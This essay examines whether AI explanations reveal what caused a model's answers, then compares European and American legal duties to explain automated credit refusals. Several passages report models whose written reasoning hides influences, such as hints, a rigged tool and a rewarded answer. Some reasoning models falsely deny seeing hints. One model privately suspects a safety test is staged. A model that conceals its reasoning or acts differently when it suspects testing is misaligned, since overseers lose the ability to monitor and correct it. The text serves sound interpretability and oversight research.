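In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models questions with added text that suggested a particular answer. The models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) calls this the foundational demonstration that features of a prompt can influence modern language models without appearing in their explanations.

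The bank could run the same test by giving the model an application, then the same application with a note that a senior manager expects a refusal. If the model approves the first and refuses the second, the note passes the but-for test and is a cause of the refusal. If the model's reasoning for the refusal mentions only missed payments, the loan officer would not learn about the note from that reasoning.

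Later work extended the finding to reasoning models. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, some of them wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" even though the hint demonstrably affected their answers. This is worse than failing to mention the hint, because it would mislead even a reader who thought to ask about hints.

Another kind of test changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2023 study in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld conclude that the answer did not depend on the written steps. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from hints because, as with the two assassins, a backup can hide a cause. The model may have used its written steps the first time and reached the same answer without them the second time.

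*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is partly right, since no explanation lists every cause. If the manager's note only tipped the balance in a close case, A's missed payments could also have been a real cause of the refusal, and a paragraph about them would be incomplete but not false. But an auditor who relied on that paragraph to check for improper influence would miss the influence of the manager's note.

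Developers have more recently become concerned that models may put less of their reasoning into words. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning people are less able to catch problems by reading it. The text these models write could be accurate and still leave out more of what caused a decision.

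### Which sentence led to which?

People can misread even faithful text. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which earlier sentences in a model's reasoning influenced a later one.

They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve 15 school maths problems, and split the reasoning into sentences, which they called steps. To find out what influenced a target step, they deleted one earlier step, kept all the others, and had the model write the target step again. In symbols, step c influenced step t if

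M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁ without s_c).

Here q is the problem, s₁ to sₜ₋₁ are the steps before the target, M is the next step the model writes, and ≉ means the two results differ in meaning. The researchers removed randomness from the model's choice of words so that only the deletion could change the result. Another language model rated how similar the old and new steps were, and the researchers used only the clear cases.

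Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target step and marked four earlier steps, exactly one of which had influenced the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target step would begin if the influential step were missing.

Participants were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best participant scored 48 per cent. Participants did no better if they had a scientific or technical background, used AI often or already knew about reasoning text. Spending longer on a question didn't help either. On half of the questions, at least 50 per cent of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40 per cent of the time.

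Scores were 37.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 20.9 per cent for Qwen-3. A score below chance suggests that something drew people to the wrong steps. One question shows what this might be. It uses a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The natural choice is an earlier step that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but the right answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that remark, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find".

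But a reader who chose the restatement would have been partly right. The problem itself also includes the figure of 60 metres, so the model could still get it from there after the researchers deleted the restatement. The test also measures the effect on the model's next sentence, not on its final answer, so deleting the remark about breaking the problem down might not have changed the total of 540 metres.

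The study is therefore good evidence that people cannot tell by reading which sentences a model's next step depends on, and that they may dismiss an influential sentence as filler. It is weaker evidence that they misunderstand why the model gave its answer, because both models solved all of these problems correctly and might have done so with much less reasoning. Researchers could use harder problems and ask people which steps would change the final answer if removed, which would be closer to what a loan officer needs to know.

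### Predicting answers to changed questions

Other researchers have used counterfactual simulation, in which people read an explanation of one answer and predict the model's answers to related questions. In an example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, and explained that most people in Morocco are Muslim and that pork is not commonly eaten there. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it gave the opposite answer. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it gave the reader a false idea of how the model would behave.

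Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens:

precision = (changed questions on which the reader's prediction matches the model's answer) / (changed questions to which the explanation implies an answer).

Human readers made the predictions for one task, which used yes-or-no questions about general knowledge. GPT-4 took the place of human readers for the other task, in which the model chose the better of two replies to an online post.

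| Model | Kind of text | Precision, general knowledge (human readers) | Precision, choosing replies (GPT-4 as reader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Reasoning before the answer | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Explanation after the answer | 76.8% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | Reasoning before the answer | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Explanation after the answer | 83.9% | 91.5% |

The researchers expected reasoning written before the answer to be more precise, because the answer depends on it, but found no clear difference. Precision also leaves out questions to which an explanation implies no answer, about four in ten on the general knowledge task. Nobody made predictions without an explanation, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped. They did affect what people predicted, since precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 per cent when the researchers made a model explain an answer it had not chosen.

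People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its facts and logic. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (about 0.02), although raters agreed with one another moderately well (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore make its explanations more convincing without making them more informative.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* reports an experiment in which 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to changed questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or about 15 more right answers out of 700, a difference that could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5.

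Explanations appeared far more useful when language models made the predictions instead of volunteers. A weaker model's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. But the predictions of the model standing in for the volunteers matched theirs only 60 per cent of the time, and random guesses would match half the time. People's accuracy rose on five of the seven types of changed question, stayed the same on one and fell on another, so the claim in the paper's summary that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models is too strong for people.

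The volunteers' notes suggest when an explanation helps. One explanation mentioned programmes that give eligible pupils free or cheaper school lunches. A volunteer used this to predict whether the model would say that few pupils are guaranteed lunch, and the model applied the explanation's rule to that question too. In another case, the model compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that it would call police work dangerous. The paper cites this as an example of a persuasive detail that can lead people to abandon a correct prediction.

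Both studies tested models that are now several generations old. Newer models may apply their stated reasons more consistently, but finding out would require an experiment that compares people's predictions with and without the explanations.

### Translating internal activity into words

If a model's own text leaves out part of the cause, researchers can look for the missing part inside the network. Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year, the team has turned to research that could help with safety sooner. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

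One newer approach translates a model's internal activity into sentences. As a language model processes each word fragment, every layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two networks, both adapted from the model they wanted to study. The first turns an activation h into a short description. The second uses only that description to produce an estimate ĥ of the activation. Training adjusts both networks to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between the original and the estimate.

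They report the quality of the result as

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means that the system does no better than always guessing the average. Scores for three Claude models were between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic explains the indirect method by pointing out that nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so researchers can't check a description against the truth.

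This score doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. The researchers therefore first trained both networks on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, then penalised the first network for drifting too far from that style.

Some researchers instead read activations by training models to answer questions about them, but they can train only on questions whose answers they already know. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of the Jacobian lens, which picks out concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. Sentences are easier to read than lists of concepts and can express how ideas relate.

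Translations have revealed causes that were missing from a model's own words. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The translations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on that result. A separate method, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this account.

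In another case, an early version of the same model sometimes replied in Russian to people who had written in English. The translations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to look for a fault in the training data, where they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

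The descriptions also contain false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than names, quotations and other details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring word fragments. They advise people to read for themes, but they could check only claims about the text the model was processing, so they don't know whether this advice works for claims about its reasoning.

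More training does not solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting the model's behaviour. To address this, Chen trains the system on the whole range of activations that would fit a description instead of a single one, which slows the growth of unsupported details. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, reconstruct the original text from the activation and have a separate model answer questions about it. This recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the gist than the best earlier method, and up to 9.3 points more of the details.

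### What has the reader of a translation understood?

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify an internal state without explaining what the state does. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state becomes active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second network may be able to recover the activation from the first claim alone. In that case, deleting the claim about softening bad news, or replacing it with a false one that had equally little effect on the estimate, would leave the score unchanged.

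They contrast this with an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Replacing the feature tested its effect on the answer, which would probably not have changed this way if the feature had played no part.

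Researchers can run similar tests on translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but included a line of code that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation of its activations, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own. The model then gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the translation had captured what the model believed about the reward.

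Šekrst and Geld reply that the experiment shows only that some internal state affected the choice. That state might be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency to give certain outputs. This is a fair objection to the word "belief", but knowing that changing the state changes the answer is already useful to someone who wants to know what caused the even numbers.

Their objection is stronger when no such test can settle the question. In a safety test, Opus 4.6 could have blackmailed an engineer but did not. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but a translation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To check whether translations can detect such suspicions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared tests with real use, made prompts more realistic, and pushed the model's activity towards or away from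 awareness of being in a test. The translations changed as expected each time. Šekrst and Geld answer that a state that only tracked how artificial a prompt looked would have changed the same way. In that case, a reader would be right that the model distinguishes tests from real use but could be wrong about how it uses that distinction.

These studies also provide little direct evidence about human readers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used language models to grade most of the translations, and the auditors in their main practical test were AI agents. Agents with translations were better at finding out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved than agents without them. The researchers' own discovery of the faulty training data suggests that experts can benefit too, but they also had access to the data and other ways to check their guesses.

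Suppose the loan officer reads a translation that mentions A's postcode. This gives him a possible cause that the model's own paragraph left out, but he doesn't know whether the postcode affected the decision or was only represented in the model. He could find out by running the model again with a different postcode. Even if that reversed the refusal, to understand how the decision depended on the postcode he would still have to learn which other postcodes make a difference, and for which applicants.

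## What must a person affected by a decision be able to understand?

The loan officer can rerun the bank's model with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, but Applicant A cannot. What she learns about her refusal therefore depends largely on what the law requires the bank to tell her. European and American law both entitle her to reasons, but they require different kinds of text.

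### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires this information when a fully automated decision significantly affects someone.

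The agency had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. In 2019, an Austrian federal court found that CK could not tell from this how the agency had arrived at her score. The agency gave her nothing further, and the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went back to court, and in 2022 the Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her.

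They had already consulted an expert, who thought CK needed at least the data the agency had used, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Someone good at arithmetic could have reproduced the score from that information.

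The Court of Justice chose a different standard, holding that CK has a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The agency must describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used. Giving her only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But the agency cannot use the complexity of its calculations as a reason to refuse an explanation.

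The court reasons from what CK might do with the explanation. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, but the court says these rights cannot fully protect people who do not understand the reasons for the decision. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the explanation must enable a person to "understand and challenge" the decision.

The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the calculation the agency used. If the agency used one calculation for the phone operator and described another to CK, it must explain the one that led to the refusal. A list of facts would probably not satisfy the duty, because it would not give CK the reasons she needs to contest the result. The phrase about "which" data she must be able to understand might suggest otherwise when read alone, but that reading fits poorly with the rest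 of the judgment.

A company also cannot refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming a trade secret. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal one or expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much CK may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, but the Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a law.

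### How different data would have changed the result

The court suggested that the Vienna judges could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This counterfactual explanation suits a refused applicant because she probably wants to know why she was refused rather than accepted.

The court permitted this method but did not require it, and a single counterfactual may not meet the judgment's other requirements. If the bank told Applicant A only that she would have got the loan with one fewer missed payment, she would not know that it had also used her income. The method works even less well for Applicant B, because the bank would have to describe a combination of changes.

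### What the AI Act adds

Under the GDPR, a bank might avoid the duty to explain by having a loan officer make the final decision. The Court of Justice limited this in 2023, when it held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if it plays a determining role in the lender's choice (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). A case could still fall outside the rule if the officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

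The EU's AI Act covers more of these mixed decisions. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, lets people ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

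Article 86 applies only where no other EU law already provides this right. The European consumer organisation BEUC interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence wherever both would apply. Credit applicants have a further right under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which SmarterArticles says applies from 20 November 2026. It entitles them to a clear explanation and human review whenever their assessment involves automated processing, even if an officer makes the decision. Article 86 may therefore matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

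Articles 13 and 14 concern the people who use an AI system. Article 13 requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known limitations. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Here the overseer is the loan officer, and Applicant A benefits only indirectly, for example if the officer notices a mistake in her file.

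In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Articles 13 and 14, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table shows the legal position of a private bank's credit model in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must be able to understand | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | The person affected by a fully automated decision | Applies |
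| Consumer Credit Directive | The applicant, if the assessment involves automated processing | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but a bank has grounds to dispute this |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The people overseeing the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |

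The amending regulation does not postpone Article 86, so it still applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date in Article 113. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk start in December 2027, and a bank could argue that its model is not legally high-risk until then. The Act also exempts most systems already in use before that date unless their design later changes significantly. Applicant A would do better to rely on the GDPR or the credit directive.

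In *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC asks for official guidelines on Article 86 because it fears the right could become purely formal without them. It wants explanations to help consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or ineffective human oversight. That is a lot to expect from a letter about one decision. A can learn from it that missed payments counted against her, but to find bias she would have to know how the model treats other people, and an auditor is much better placed to look for it.

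### The American duty to give reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern AI. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires them to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. A lender that refuses must either state its specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they can request them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. The rule applies whether a person or a program made the decision, so a lender cannot avoid it by involving a loan officer.

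The explanation can be much less detailed than in Europe. Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered, but the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had lived there too briefly. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

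A lender that uses a scoring system has to decide which reasons were the principal ones. The commentary accepts two comparisons, which can produce different results. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. With the averages from the earlier SHAP example, Applicant A's income comes first, followed by her missed payments.

The other comparison is with applicants who only just passed. Suppose they earn €30,000 on average, have missed one payment and have spent three years in a job, which gives a score of 9 − 2 + 3 = 10. Applicant A matches them on income, is two points worse on missed payments and is one point better on time in her job, so missed payments are now the only reason. A letter based on either comparison would be accurate and lawful, but the two letters might lead her to work on different things over the next year.

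### Three letters to Applicant A

Under the American rule, the bank could send this:

> We have refused your application. The principal reasons are your income and your missed payments.

Applicant A could check both facts and dispute a mistake, but she could not tell how close she had come, or that another year in her job would have been enough.

To meet the standard in the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the bank would have to write something more like this:

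> Our scoring program gave your application 9 points, and we require 10. It used your income of €30,000, your two missed payments and your four years in your present job. Income and time in a job add points, and missed payments take them away. We count a payment as missed if it arrives even one day late. You would have got the loan with one missed payment, with five years in your job, or with an income of about €33,400, if everything else had stayed the same.

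She now has several ways to act. If she can show that one of the two payments arrived on time, her score rises to 11 and she has a strong case for a new decision. She can also wait a year, although the bank may have changed its model by then. If she waits a year but misses another payment, her score will be 9 + 1 − 2 = 8, but she cannot work this out from the letter. The bank could fix this by adding its three weights to the letter. The court objected to complex formulas, but this one is simple enough to write on one line.

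If a loan officer made the decision and Article 86 applied, the letter would also have to describe the model's part in it:

> Our scoring model put your application one point below the pass mark and recommended refusing it. A loan officer reviewed the recommendation and followed it. The main elements of the decision were your income, your two missed payments and your four years in your job.

She learns from this that a person could have decided otherwise. She might ask the officer to consider why she missed the payments, which was information the model did not have. But Article 86 does not mention counterfactuals, so a bank that followed only the article's wording might leave out the most useful sentence in the previous letter. BEUC argues that the court's reasoning should apply to Article 86 too, because both laws use the language of meaningful explanation and both protect people's ability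 to exercise other rights.

### What studies of affected people show

A few researchers have studied the people such systems are used to assess. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) explained an Austrian employment algorithm to 30 people, including some whom such a system could affect. The algorithm would have sorted job-seekers by their chances of finding work, using factors such as age, gender, citizenship and education. It counted duties of care for others only for women. The public employment agency tested it briefly in 2018 but never put it into regular use.

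Participants followed a flowchart in which the algorithm assigned a fictional job-seeker, Hannah, to the middle group and an employee confirmed the result. Everyone received the same information, but some read it as text, some heard it in conversation and others explored it interactively. They then explained the algorithm in their own words and discussed whether it was fair. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding, drawn from research on teaching: whether people could explain the system, interpret it, apply what they knew, see it from other perspectives, empathise with those involved, and reflect on their own thinking.

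Participants could discuss the algorithm's fairness afterwards, but the detail and quality of their arguments varied with how well they understood it. This supports the court's view that people need to understand a decision before they can contest it. Conversation made participants more engaged and helped the researchers see what they had understood. The study divided 30 people among three formats, which is too few to show which format works best. Everyone received an explanation, so the study also cannot show how much explanations help. Most refused applicants get far less support than a conversation with a researcher.

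Later studies are closer to A's situation. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) measured how accurately 316 people understood two kinds of explanation. One kind, which is close to what the Court of Justice suggested, shows how a model's output for a single case changes as one fact varies. About 29 per cent of the participants said they knew little or nothing about credit applications. The study uses conversation to correct readers who draw conclusions that an explanation does not support. Applicant A would make such a mistake if she took "you would have got the loan with five years in your job" as a promise about next year.

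In *Trust in Transparency* (2025), participants made ten simulated loan applications, changing details such as income and the amount requested to see how the system responded. If a bank offered A a similar tool, she could see how another missed payment would affect the decision. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) tested 35 job-seekers and 35 human resources professionals on a tool for judging whether a hiring algorithm is fair. They spent about nine minutes on a tutorial and 71 minutes on the whole session, longer than most people would spend on a refusal letter. None of these studies used letters that people had received about their own refusals, so they don't show how well someone who is upset, worried about money or in a hurry would understand one.

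### Does the law test the text or the reader?

Compliance with Regulation B depends on the text of the lender's letter. A regulator can compare the reasons in the letter with the factors in the lender's model without speaking to the applicant. This makes the rule fairly easy to enforce and lets lenders know in advance whether they have complied. But a letter that gives "length of employment" as a reason complies even if the applicant misreads it to mean that she has stayed in her job too long.

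The GDPR requires an explanation that the reader can understand, but in practice judges assess the text and imagine how someone would read it. The Vienna court asked an expert what information CK needed, and the judgment mentions no test of what she understood. Article 86 of the AI Act also sets a standard for the explanation itself, which must be "clear and meaningful". Article 14 comes closest to listing the abilities a person needs, but it only requires a system that makes them possible, and a loan officer using such a system may still follow bad advice.

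The regulation that postponed Article 14 also relaxed the AI Act's duty on staff knowledge. The Act used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them only to take measures to support the development of that knowledge, so a bank can comply by running a course even if nobody learns from it.

A law that made the bank responsible for each applicant's understanding would be hard to apply, because some people will not read the letter and others will misread even a good one. Testing letters on a sample of applicants is more realistic. European data protection authorities suggest something similar in their 2018 guidelines on transparency, which define intelligible information as what an average member of the intended audience would understand and recommend user panels for organisations that are unsure. For the bank, that would mean showing the letter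 to people who have applied for loans and giving them a counterfactual simulation test.
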